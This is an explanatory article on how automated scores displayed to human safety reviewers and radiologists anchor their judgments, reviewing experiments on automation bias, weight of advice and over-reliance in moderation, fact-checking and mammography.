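# How Automated Scores Shown in Review Interfaces Anchor Human Safety Reviewers

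## How automated scores reach human reviewers

Safety reviewers check online posts, training data or AI outputs for material that breaks a rule or could cause harm. Software has often rated an item before a reviewer opens it. An *automated judge* is any model or classifier that gives an item a label, score or severity rating that a person may then review. A *displayed score* is any part of that output the reviewer can see before deciding, whether a word, a number, a colour, a flag or a confidence level. A *blind label* is one a reviewer gives without seeing any of the judge's output.

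Displayed scores can change what reviewers decide. A score can help a reviewer catch something they would have missed, but it can also lead them to repeat the automated judge's mistake. Much of the experimental evidence comes from aviation, clinical reading and general psychology. Few experiments have studied red-team reviewers, who rate the findings of adversarial tests of AI systems, so most claims about them are inferences from other fields.

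### The path of one item

Suppose a user posts a joke that reclaims a slur, and a classifier gives it a 0.82 probability of being hate speech. The example is invented, but the steps that follow are common.

Whether a post reaches a human reviewer depends first on a threshold. Under the system described in Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020), software may remove a post by itself when it is nearly certain that the post breaks the rules, and queues the post for a person when it is less certain. Most violating items never reach a reviewer. TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content in the EU in the second half of 2025 without prior human review, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. *Trading nuance for scale?*, a study of 439 million moderation decisions by eight very large platforms, also found that the platforms enforced the vast majority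 automatically.

The judge first affects reviewers by selecting which posts they see. The joke reached a reviewer because it scored 0.82; at 0.99 it might have been removed without review. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns that a model can be more confident about posts on which human raters disagree more, which keeps satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language out of human review when they need it most. That finding comes from the raters of Civil Comments, a public dataset of online comments, and other raters might disagree about different posts.

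Posts that the threshold routes to reviewers enter a queue. Meta ranks its queue by severity, how fast a post is spreading, and how likely it is to violate the rules. A reviewer who knows this can draw a conclusion about a post from its position in the queue before reading it, even if the screen shows no score. This second point of influence is an inference from the queue's design, not a measured effect.

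The item then opens on the reviewer's screen. Meta's review tool highlights slurs and the names of dangerous organisations, so the joke could appear with its worst word already highlighted. Other systems show much more. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) documents one from end to end, including the full review screen and what each control does, although its reviewers check AI-generated product advertisements, which is not safety work. When an automated judge has found a problem, the relevant question is tagged "Auto-flagged" and displays the finding with its evidence. A thumbs up copies the finding into the reviewer's own answer, while a thumbs down rejects it, with an optional note. Reviewers must rate every finding this way before they can submit.

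The controls also influence the review, separately from the tag, by affecting whose words end up in the record. When reviewers accepted a product finding, they kept the judge's description of the kind of fault 91% of the time.

Agarwaal and colleagues also had two people review 60 of the ads with every finding hidden. The two reviewers marked the product as wrong on an average of 26% of scenes, compared with 58% by majority verdict when reviewers could see the findings. These figures come from different measures and different groups of reviewers. A cleaner comparison comes from one reviewer who saw the ads both ways, two weeks apart, and marked 57% of scenes with findings and 19% without. However, this reviewer worked faster and marked fewer scenes as the session without findings went on, which complicates the comparison. Agarwaal and colleagues cannot tell how many of the extra marks were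 right. Reviewers rejected 153 of the 187 flags from the judge that checked pronunciation, so they did not simply accept whatever was on screen.

In the last step, the reviewer's decision is put to use. In the advertising system, fixed rules turn the marks into approval, editing or rejection, and a single scene with a wrong product leads to rejection. At Meta, reviewers' decisions also train the classifier, which Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* calls a "human-technology feedback loop". Decisions can also be used to evaluate automated judges. *Project Kaleidoscope* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Singapore's GovTech for testing AI applications. A language model first proposes labels and highlights claims, and a person then chooses a label. The human labels become the trusted reference for deciding which automated judges may score the remaining outputs.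 A judge qualifies if its macro F1 exceeds 0.5. Macro F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score for each label, then averages those scores.

Reviewers' decisions can influence later scores. If reviewers defer to a hate speech score of 0.82 and remove a joke, the next classifier learns from their decision that such jokes are hate speech, and the next reviewer sees a higher score for similar jokes.

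### Anchoring, automation bias and two kinds of error

*Anchoring* is the tendency to shift a judgment toward a previously seen value by more than the information in that value justifies. In the standard demonstration, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) asked people to estimate percentages, such as the share of African countries in the United Nations. Before each estimate, the experimenters spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 in front of the participant. The participant said whether the true figure was higher or lower than the wheel's number, then moved up or down from that number to reach an estimate. The median estimate was 25 among people who got 10 on the wheel and 45 among those who got 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

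The wheel of fortune's number held no information about the United Nations, and participants had watched it come up, so the whole 20-point gap between the groups is anchoring. An automated judge's score usually carries some information, so only movement beyond what that information warrants counts as anchoring. Suppose a reviewer would rate a harmful chatbot answer 4 out of 10 for severity, but enters 6 after seeing the judge's 8. If the judge's track record justifies moving only to 5, the move from 5 to 6 is anchoring.

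A person's own unfinished work can also anchor their judgment. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 gave a median estimate of 512, while those who saw the same numbers in descending order gave 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably both groups multiplied the first few terms and then adjusted too little. A reviewer's hurried first impression could act in the same way, which matters when a design asks for one.

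*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without adequately checking it against other evidence. For example, a reviewer who sees "safe" beside a long chatbot transcript might approve it after reading only the opening lines. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A *commission error* is following a wrong suggestion, such as removing a post that condemns racism because the classifier flagged it as racist. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, such as approving a transcript that contains weapon instructions but carries no warning.

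Anchoring and automation bias overlap but differ. Anchoring means adjusting too little from the displayed score, which can happen even when a reviewer reads every line of the transcript. A reviewer who clicks "accept" without reading shows automation bias instead, because they never tried to adjust the score.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka used a simple flight simulation to measure how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong instructions. Eighty students tracked a target while watching gauges and a map, and one group also had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students in that group knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always right. On average, they still missed 2.44 of the six unannounced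 events, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions.

Overall, though, the aided group did better, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for the unaided group. The aid improved responses on most events and worsened them on the few where it failed. In safety review, those few are the main reason for having a person there. Overestimating the aid can't explain the worse responses, because participants guessed that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%. The participants were students watching gauges, so applying these findings to moderators or red-teamers is an inference.

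### Four routes from score to judgment

A displayed score can influence a reviewer's judgment by providing information, setting a starting point, directing the search for evidence, or letting the reviewer save effort. One score can do several of these at once.

An automated score can legitimately influence reviewers by giving them information. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that in MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading. It is reasonable for reviewers to move towards a good automated judge's score, but how far depends on how accurate the judge and the reviewer each are.

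The wheel of fortune experiment isolates the route in which a score acts as a starting point. Yocco (2026), in *The Anchoring Effect in AI-Assisted Decisions*, explains this route with an invented example in which someone who would have chosen a price of $120 sees a suggested $150 and settles on $135. Each step away from the suggestion takes mental effort, so people stop at the first value that seems good enough. A pre-filled field also changes the user's task from working out an answer to checking whether the existing one is close enough.

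Scores also steer attention. A highlighted slur draws the eye to one word, and a "hate speech" label can lead a reviewer to look for hostility and overlook signs of irony. The absence of a flag also affects where people look. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. They argue that readers learn, correctly, that an unmarked area is probably clear, and so search it less. This makes them more likely to miss a cancer that the software has missed. False marks also do harm, because a true mark in a cluster of obviously false ones is easy to dismiss.

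The advertising data are consistent with this. In scenes that more than one reviewer saw, 26 of the 29 product problems that the judge had not flagged were marked by only one reviewer, compared with 30 of the 260 that it had flagged. Some of those lone marks may be mistaken, but whether anyone caught an unflagged problem seems to have depended heavily on which reviewers saw the scene.

Automated scores can also influence reviewers because agreeing with a label takes less thought than working one out. People may do this knowingly. Alberdi and colleagues cite earlier work in which operators knew that a tool was unreliable but relied on it anyway to keep their attention for other tasks. In Skitka's experiment, students who felt that the aid took over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. Yet the aided students did not report a lighter workload, and the advertising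 reviewers took longer with findings on screen, a median of 4.1 minutes compared with 2.9 without them. Showing many findings can add work overall while still making it easy to agree with any one of them.

It is important to distinguish the routes because a remedy for one may do nothing about another. Hiding the score blocks all four, but it also deprives reviewers of the information the score provides. Asking reviewers for a provisional answer before showing the score gives them their own starting point. However, Alberdi and colleagues point out that this may not restore a thorough search, and may even shorten the search if it adds time pressure. It also does little about reviewers who have become less cautious with borderline cases because they rely on the software to catch them.

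To reduce automation bias, Kaleidoscope requires reviewers to select a label from the full list instead of approving the model's suggestion. Careless agreement then takes more effort, but the fix is partial because the suggested label and the highlights stay on screen, where they still give reviewers a starting point and steer their attention. It is unknown whether the rule reduces bias, because Tan and colleagues ran a usability pilot, not a controlled comparison.

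Training also reduced only one kind of error. In a second experiment, Skitka taught some participants about commission and omission errors and how to avoid them. These participants followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed as many events that the aid didn't announce as everyone else. Telling people that they must verify the aid's instructions made no reliable difference, and neither did printing "Verify" beside each one.

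### Why organisations display scores and still count on the human

Speed is the most obvious reason. In MASAI, AI support cut the screen-reading workload by 44%. Platforms face volumes that no workforce could read. TikTok, for example, removed about 112 million items in the EU in the six months covered by Mobile Marketing Reads. Meta said that AI was doing half of its content review by June 2026 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*).

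Showing findings may also make reviewers more consistent with each other. One of the two advertising reviewers marked far fewer scenes than the other when findings were hidden, but marked 59% of scenes on shared ads when they were shown, close to the colleagues' 64%. This closer agreement is weak evidence of better judgment, because reviewers may agree simply because they saw the same findings.

The material also harms the people who look at it. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the commentator Charles Arthur on moderators who continually face the worst content and come away traumatised. But Arthur is discussing handing the work to AI altogether. A displayed label spares reviewers only if they then look at less of the item, which weakens the check.

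Organisations tend to treat the human label as a second opinion, which is sound in principle because people and classifiers make different mistakes. Meta credits its technology with catching repeated violations and obviously graphic content, and its reviewers with making better decisions in ambiguous cases. If a classifier misses one violation in ten, and a person who examines every item independently also misses one in ten, together they miss one in a hundred. But if the person sees only the items the classifier flags, the pair still misses at least one in ten, because the person can't catch anything the classifier missed.

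Claims about accuracy rest on the same assumption. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) includes a company statement that Meta's newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content. Any such figure depends on who decided what counted as a mistake and whether they had already seen the classifier's verdict. A stored human label does not show whether the reviewer had seen that verdict unless the organisation also recorded what was on the reviewer's screen.

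## Measuring how far a displayed score moves a judgment

To measure the effect of a displayed score, researchers compare a reviewer's decision with the one that reviewer would have made without it. This is easiest when the reviewer gives a number twice. Suppose a reviewer rates a chatbot's answer 3 out of 10 for severity, sees that the automated judge gave it 8, and changes the rating to 5. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance to the judge's score that the reviewer covered:

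weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial) = (5 − 3) / (8 − 3) = 0.4

A reviewer who ignores the score has a weight of 0, and one who adopts it has a weight of 1. The weight is undefined when the reviewer and judge agree from the start, and erratic when they nearly agree. For example, a reviewer who starts at 7, sees 8 and settles on 9 has a weight of 2. Averages can also mislead, because the mean weight is 0.4 whether 40% of reviewers copy the judge's score and the rest ignore it, or every reviewer moves two-fifths of the way toward it.

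Labels such as "safe" and "harmful" have no distance between them, so researchers instead count how often people switch labels. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person ends up with the AI's answer on items where their own answer differed from it. The measure excludes items where the two answers match because reliance is undefined there. Counting every agreement would also overstate the AI's influence, since people often agree with an AI whose output they haven't seen. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), people predicted whether students would pass a class, and those who worked without seeing the AI's predictions still matched them on 62.3% of trials.

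Neither measure shows whether the movement helped. To find out, researchers compare accuracy on items where the AI was right with accuracy on items where it was wrong. Overall accuracy in the student experiment was almost the same with the AI's predictions (61% to 61.9%, depending on the group) as without them (61.9%). But on trials where the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people working alone were right 61.8% of the time, while people who saw its prediction and had just as long to answer were right 37.5% of the time. This is *over-reliance*, which means doing worse with the automated output than without it on items where that output is wrong. *Under-reliance* is failing to use the output on items where it is right, as when the same aided group rejected 14% of the AI's correct, high-confidence predictions.

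The *copying rate*, c, is the share of items on which a reviewer adopts the displayed verdict regardless of their own judgment. We can estimate it by assuming that reviewers decide the remaining items as they would have alone, with accuracy a. When there are only two labels and the judge is wrong, every copied verdict is an error, so accuracy falls from a to (1 − c) × a. In the student experiment, 37.5% = (1 − c) × 61.8%, so c is about 0.39. The true rate may be lower, since this estimate also includes cases where people weighed the prediction and changed their minds. Copying also inflates the judge's measured agreement with its reviewers.

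### Designs for comparing judgments with and without the score

In a before-and-after experiment, each person answers, sees the judge's output and answers again. The first answer gives researchers a starting point for every item, so they can calculate a weight of advice for each decision and collect a great deal of data. For *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid gathered 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after an AI recommendation.

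However, reviewers can change their answers on a second look even if the screen shows nothing new, and they may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have committed to. A before-and-after design also can't detect whether the score makes people search less, because they finish searching before it appears, whereas many review tools show the score from the start.

A between-groups experiment randomly assigns some people to see the score and others to work without it. It can reproduce the real review screen, and nobody has to give a provisional answer. But it measures only the average effect, and it needs many participants because people differ in skill. The score must also be the only difference between the groups. Rastogi and colleagues gave their unaided group 25 seconds per trial, while the aided groups averaged about 17.5. The fair comparison is therefore on low-confidence trials, where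 one aided group also had 25 seconds.

Researchers can also have the same person judge the same items both with the score shown and with it hidden. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 33 radiologists read chest X-rays from 60 patients four times each, with and without AI predictions and with and without the patient's clinical history. Repeat readings of a patient were at least two weeks apart. The radiologists' assessments moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session, so the gap seems to have been long enough for them to forget it.

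This design removes differences in skill and in the difficulty of cases, but it took 240 readings per person. Even then, a change on a single case may be chance, because people don't always give the same answer twice. The same project tried two less demanding designs. In one, 159 radiologists read different patients' cases in each condition, which avoided the memory problem, but the researchers could not see how anyone's view of a particular patient changed. In the other, 35 radiologists read each case without the AI and then with it, so the researchers could not separate the AI's effect from that of a second reading.

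Across all three designs, showing radiologists the AI's predictions moved their probability estimates 18.3% closer to those predictions, on average. It did not significantly improve the radiologists' average agreement with a panel of experts, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. Judging whether the radiologists moved too far or not far enough requires knowing how far they should have moved.

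### How far a reviewer should move

Suppose an automated judge flags 90% of harmful items and 20% of harmless ones. A flag is then 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 times as likely on a harmful item as on a harmless one. By Bayes' rule, a reviewer who sees a flag should multiply the odds of harm by 4.5.

A reviewer who thinks an item has a 30% chance of being harmful starts with odds of 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. The flag raises these odds to about 1.93, which is a probability of 1.93 / 2.93, or about 66%. Moving from 30% to 66% is therefore a large shift but shows no bias. A reviewer who stops at 50% has under-responded to the flag, and one who goes to 85% has over-responded.

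The absence of a flag is also informative. This judge leaves 10% of harmful items and 80% of harmless ones unflagged, so the reviewer should multiply the odds of harm by 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125, which lowers the probability from 30% to about 5%. Being less suspicious of an unflagged item is reasonable if the judge's measured error rates hold for that kind of item.

The calculation assumes that, once we know whether an item is harmful, the judge's errors are independent of the reviewer's evidence. For example, the judge must catch 90% of harmful items both among those the reviewer finds obvious and among those the reviewer finds doubtful. This assumption often fails because the judge and the reviewer look at the same material. If a slur made both of them suspicious, a reviewer who multiplies their odds by 4.5 counts the slur twice. Suppose that, among items reviewers consider 30% likely to be harmful,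 the judge flags 60% of the harmful ones and 40% of the harmless ones. The correct multiplier is 1.5, so a flag should raise the reviewer's estimate to about 39%. Shared errors also cause the two checks together to miss more harm than independent checks would.

In the radiology experiment, the AI and the radiologists drew on the same X-ray. The model that best fitted the radiologists' answers was one in which they gave the AI's prediction too little weight and also treated it as independent of their own reading. Treating it as independent can make a display harmful by pushing a reader away from a correct decision. Too little weight alone can't do this, because the reader still moves in the right direction but stops too soon.

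Guo and colleagues apply the same idea to choices between a person's answer and an AI's. Their benchmark is an ideal decision-maker who sees both answers and picks the one more likely to be right. They split the shortfall from this ideal into two parts: the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely, and the loss from following it on the wrong items. When they reanalysed an experiment that used law school admission questions, they found that participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but that this caused little of the loss. Most of it came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions, so making these participants more sceptical of all its answers would have improved their decisions very little.

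### Was it bias to follow a judge described as 85% accurate?

Rastogi and colleagues interpreted the drop in accuracy on the AI's wrong predictions as evidence of anchoring. Jason Collins disputes this in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (2025). The experimenters told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and chose 15 training examples to match, but its accuracy was about 60% on the main task in the larger experiment. Collins argues that people who believed what they were told, and had seen it confirmed in training, were right to follow the AI, so their errors don't show a bias.

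The rational benchmark can test this objection. If an AI is right 85% of the time, the odds that it is right are about 5.7 to 1. Participants working alone were right about 62% of the time, or odds of about 1.6 to 1. If the two are independent, the AI has about a 78% chance of being right in a typical disagreement. So a participant who believed the 85% figure should have sided with the AI unless their own evidence was unusually strong. On the low-confidence trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated copying rate was only 0.39. Given what they had been told, participants may well have followed the AI too little.

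With the true figure of 60%, the participant and the AI are about equally likely to be right in a typical disagreement. That fits the overall results, in which participants lost about as much from the AI's wrong predictions as they gained from its right ones.

Rastogi and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with 47 people, in which they reversed eight of the AI's correct predictions and varied the time allowed. Participants rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. We would expect this if people start from the AI's answer and need time to adjust away from it. But extra time also lets people study the student's record, and a rational person with stronger evidence of their own would disagree with the AI more often. Rastogi and colleagues measured anchoring by how often people agreed with the AI, and we can't tell the two explanations apart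 from that rate alone.

Collins is right about this experiment, but it doesn't follow that people always use advice rationally. *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality* (Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova, 2026) found that advice influenced people's guesses regardless of how good they believed it to be, even though they had a financial incentive to guess well. A rational person would give more weight to advice they thought was better. The study was about advice in general, not AI.

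Displayed scores can make reviewers less accurate whether or not anchoring is the cause. Suppose a safety team tells its reviewers that a classifier is 95% accurate, a figure measured on ordinary posts, and then gives them posts written to fool it. The reviewers could reason well from that figure and still approve harmful material. Telling them the classifier's accuracy on such posts would help more than warning them about anchoring. This is an inference from the student experiment, which did not test safety reviewers.

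Collins also suspects that if the AI really had been 85% accurate, people's mistake would have been departing from its advice too much. Testing that requires an experiment that describes the AI honestly.

### Less effort and too little movement

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) reports such a test, run by two of the economists behind the radiology experiment and a colleague. Members of the US public judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Each screen showed a statement, the AI's probability that it was true, a link to a Google search, and a slider for the participant's own probability. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct classification, and greater accuracy raised their chance of winning a $20 prize. They learned the right answer after every statement.

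The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers adjusted its probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements it rated at 70% were true. They explained this to participants and checked that participants understood. Participants therefore didn't have to guess how good the AI was, which avoids the problem Collins identified.

In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements with the AI's probability on screen. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost exactly the 73.3% they would have scored by always following the AI. But when the AI's probability was 50%, and following it would have been no better than a coin toss, participants were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, where the AI was most informative, they under-responded to it and did worse than if they had followed it.

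Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI rated it 50% likely to be true. They were also less likely to click the search link or consult other sources.

These results are compatible because people can check less without following the AI more. Gathering evidence and weighing it are separate steps, so a confident score can lead someone to gather less evidence, and they can still overweight what they find. The researchers fitted a model in which 1 is the correct weight for each source. Participants gave the AI a weight of 0.8 and their own evidence 1.6.

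Suppose true and false statements are equally common, the AI gives a statement a 90% chance of being true, and a participant's quick search turns up evidence that favours "false" by 4 to 1. The AI's odds are 9 to 1 in favour of "true", so the correct combined odds are 9 to 4, or a 69% chance that the statement is true. But a weight of 0.8 reduces the AI's odds to about 6 to 1, and a weight of 1.6 raises the participant's to about 9 to 1. The participant therefore puts the chance that the statement is true at about 39% and answers "false".

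Most of the harm to accuracy came from overconfidence. The researchers estimate that correcting the weight participants gave their own evidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the weight they gave the AI would raise it by only 0.1. Of the statements that participants rated as certainly false, 29% were true. The lost effort mattered less, because even on statements that the AI rated below 25%, where the effect was largest, seeing the score reduced the chance that a participant's own evidence pointed the right way by only 2.7 points.

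Radiologists seem to under-respond for a different reason. In an earlier version of the radiology study, their weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.87 for their own reading, so they undervalued the AI without overvaluing themselves. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs are more open to advice but overrate themselves. Safety reviewers could fall into either group, and nobody appears to have measured their weights.

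In the second stage, 2,000 new participants each judged eight statements under each of five arrangements. In two arrangements, the AI decided the statements it was confident about and left the rest to people.

| Who decided, and what people saw | Accuracy | Average time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decided everything, with no AI score | 68.9% | 48.3 seconds |
| People decided everything and saw the AI's exact score | 72.3% | 44.6 seconds |
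| People decided everything and saw one of three scores (24%, 57% or 81%) | 72.5% | 44.6 seconds |
| AI decided confident cases; people decided the rest with no score | 74.7% | 16.0 seconds |
| AI decided confident cases; people decided the rest and saw its score | 74.9% | 20.0 seconds |

The reported times count zero time for statements the AI decided. When people decided every statement, displaying the AI's score improved accuracy by about 3.5 points, even though they put in less effort and responded too little to the score. But once the AI handled the confident cases, displaying its score on the rest made no significant difference. Those scores were close to 50% and held little information. Hiding them would have sacrificed almost no accuracy and kept the human judgments independent.

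That result depends on a fairly weak AI and on statements that nobody had written to deceive it. The researchers also estimated the effect of using GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, with web search. On its own, it classified 86.4% of a sample of the statements correctly. They predicted that accuracy would be 83.0% if people saw its score and made every decision themselves, because people would overrule it too often. This projection assumes that people would respond to a given probability from the new model as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o.

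## Wrong suggestions in clinical reading

Experiments on doctors who read scans and case notes provide some of the clearest evidence of how experts respond to a wrong suggestion. The cases usually have a reference answer, such as a biopsy result or the agreed opinion of senior specialists, so researchers know when a suggestion is wrong. Researchers can also plant errors and observe how readers respond. Safety reviewers seldom have a reference answer as firm, since people can disagree about whether a joke is hate speech even after long discussion. None of the experiments involved safety reviewers, so applying the results to moderation or red-teaming is an inference.

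### Mammograms and a simulated AI

Several of these experiments use BI-RADS, radiologists' standard scale for grading breast images. Of its five main categories, 1 and 2 mean benign, 3 means uncertain, and 4 and 5 mean suspected cancer. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the category helps doctors decide what to do next, from routine screening to a biopsy, but is not a diagnosis.

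In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with help from a simulated system that the radiologists believed was AI. It suggested the correct category for the first 10 mammograms, which gave them a reason to trust it, and a wrong category for 12 of the next 40. The table combines the results with the experience levels given in Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

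| Readers | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 10.8 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, averaging 4.0 on the study's measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced ones. In a clinic, such errors would lead to healthy women having tests they don't need.

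The gap between the two accuracy columns combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones, because nobody graded the mammograms without suggestions. The researchers acknowledged this limitation, according to Diagnostic Imaging. If the inexperienced readers would have scored 75% alone, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 55 points. If they would have scored 45%, wrong suggestions lowered it by about 25 points and right ones raised it by about 35. The experiment shows that suggestions strongly influenced readers, but measuring over-reliance requires an unaided score.

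The copying rate, c, gives a rough estimate of that missing score. Under the same assumptions as in the student experiment, readers with unaided accuracy a are right (1 − c) × a of the time when the suggestion is wrong and c + (1 − c) × a of the time when it is right. The difference between these two rates is c. This gives a c of about 0.60 and an a of about 49% for the inexperienced readers, and a c of about 0.37 and an a of about 72% for the very experienced readers.

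On these figures, an AI that was right on 28 of 40 mammograms would have raised the inexperienced readers' overall accuracy from 49% to about 62%, and left the very experienced readers at about 71%. This estimate assumes that readers copied right and wrong suggestions equally often, and that the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were no harder than the others. Both assumptions may be wrong. Still, the estimate shows that the AI could have helped inexperienced readers overall, even though their accuracy fell from 80% to 20% when its suggestions were wrong.

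It is also unclear how much of the copying was due to bias. The inexperienced readers gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of 9 out of 10 and their own grading a median of 2. Anyone who held both beliefs would be right to follow the AI nearly every time. Collins raised a similar objection to the student experiment, in which participants also had good reason to overestimate the AI.

Accuracy figures don't show why readers change their answers. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had changed theirs after seeing AI output. When they changed the category, their reasons were fairly evenly split: the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked, they trusted it more than their first judgment, or the reason was unclear. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI.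 Being shown an overlooked lesion is a good reason to change a grade, but trusting the AI doesn't involve checking the image again.

### Readers who also worked without the AI

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) included the unaided comparison that the mammography experiment lacked. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in artery walls, on brain scans from 20 patients. They each read every scan once with commercial detection software and once without it, at least four weeks apart. In ten cases the software had raised a false alarm, often by mistaking a loop in a blood vessel for an aneurysm. These were real errors by a product in routine use, although the researchers selected cases to include them.

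The researchers compared each reader's ratings of the same stretch of artery with and without the false alarm. The three inexperienced readers, who had at most a year of neuroradiology, chose "certainly not present" in 19 of 30 ratings on their own but in only 7 of 30 when the software had marked an aneurysm. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times with the false alarm and 9 times without it. The three moderately experienced readers went from 18 "certainly not present" ratings to 14, a difference that could be chance, and the three very experienced readers gave 19 both times.

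Most of the ratings that rose with the software had been "certainly not present" without it, so the false alarms swayed readers who were otherwise certain, not only those already in doubt.

Yet the readers whom the software misled most also gained the most from it. The inexperienced group found 69% of the aneurysms without the software and all of them with it. Very experienced readers had little room to improve, but they read the scans about 23% faster with the software and showed no overall shift towards its false alarms. That result comes from three people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Readers also had to look at the software's marks before the original scan, which may have increased its influence. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians defer more when they see an AI's recommendation first.

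Two radiologists said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up a finding the software marked, even if they doubted that it was an aneurysm. The software would then change the reader's recorded decision but not their belief, so this is neither anchoring nor automation bias. By inference, a moderator who has to justify every disagreement with a classifier might also go along with it despite doubts, and warning that moderator about bias would not help.

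Many of the readers assumed that the software's makers had tuned it to catch nearly everything, and worried little about aneurysms it might miss. Kim and colleagues chose cases for the software's false alarms and correct detections, so the experiment did not test whether this confidence was safe.

Sánchez reports on an eye-tracking study of breast screening in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that readers looked at these cases less often and for less time. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, because the same readers did better without the prompts. The result also supports Alberdi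 and colleagues' argument that people search an area less when software leaves it unmarked.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a larger simulated study with similar results, in which wrong AI recommendations reduced the diagnostic accuracy of 223 healthcare professionals significantly below baseline.

### What experience protects against

More experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions better in both the mammography and aneurysm experiments. One likely reason is that they can recognise a suggestion that doesn't fit the case. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested this with 20 radiology residents and written reports of 15 invented breast cases. Each report came with an AI-generated percentage estimate of cancer risk and a short interpretation.

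Every case had two versions, one with an estimate that agreed with the experts' view and one with an estimate 33 to 80 percentage points away from the first. Each resident saw only one version of a case, chosen at random. Because the same cases appeared with both right and wrong estimates, differences in case difficulty can't explain the results.

Residents in their first three years chose the correct management, such as a biopsy or routine screening, in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. Fourth- and fifth-year residents, who had completed a breast-imaging rotation, did so in 90.7% and 89.3% of cases. The most worrying errors involved cancers with falsely low estimates, where the first- to third-year residents' accuracy fell from 92% to 48%.

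The residents also rated their confidence in each AI estimate from 1 to 5. The advanced residents' median confidence was 5 for right estimates and 1 for wrong ones, so they could evidently tell the two apart. The early-stage residents' median fell only from 4 to 3. They seem to have noticed that something was wrong but weren't sure enough to reject the estimate.

Written reports may have made the wrong estimates easier to spot. The reports already described the findings, so a resident who knew what those findings implied could see that the estimate contradicted them. On a real mammogram, the resident would first have to find the lesion. The experiment also had no unaided group, so the early-stage residents' 32-point gap again combines the help from right estimates with the harm from wrong ones. Even with right estimates, these residents assigned only 44% of the cancers to the correct BI-RADS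 group, so some of their errors came from a lack of knowledge.

Less knowledgeable readers have good reason to rely more on an AI. Experience can therefore reduce the influence of wrong suggestions by giving readers stronger evidence of their own, even if it doesn't make them better at judging how far to trust the AI.

The protection is also incomplete, since very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment still did far worse with wrong suggestions than with right ones. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

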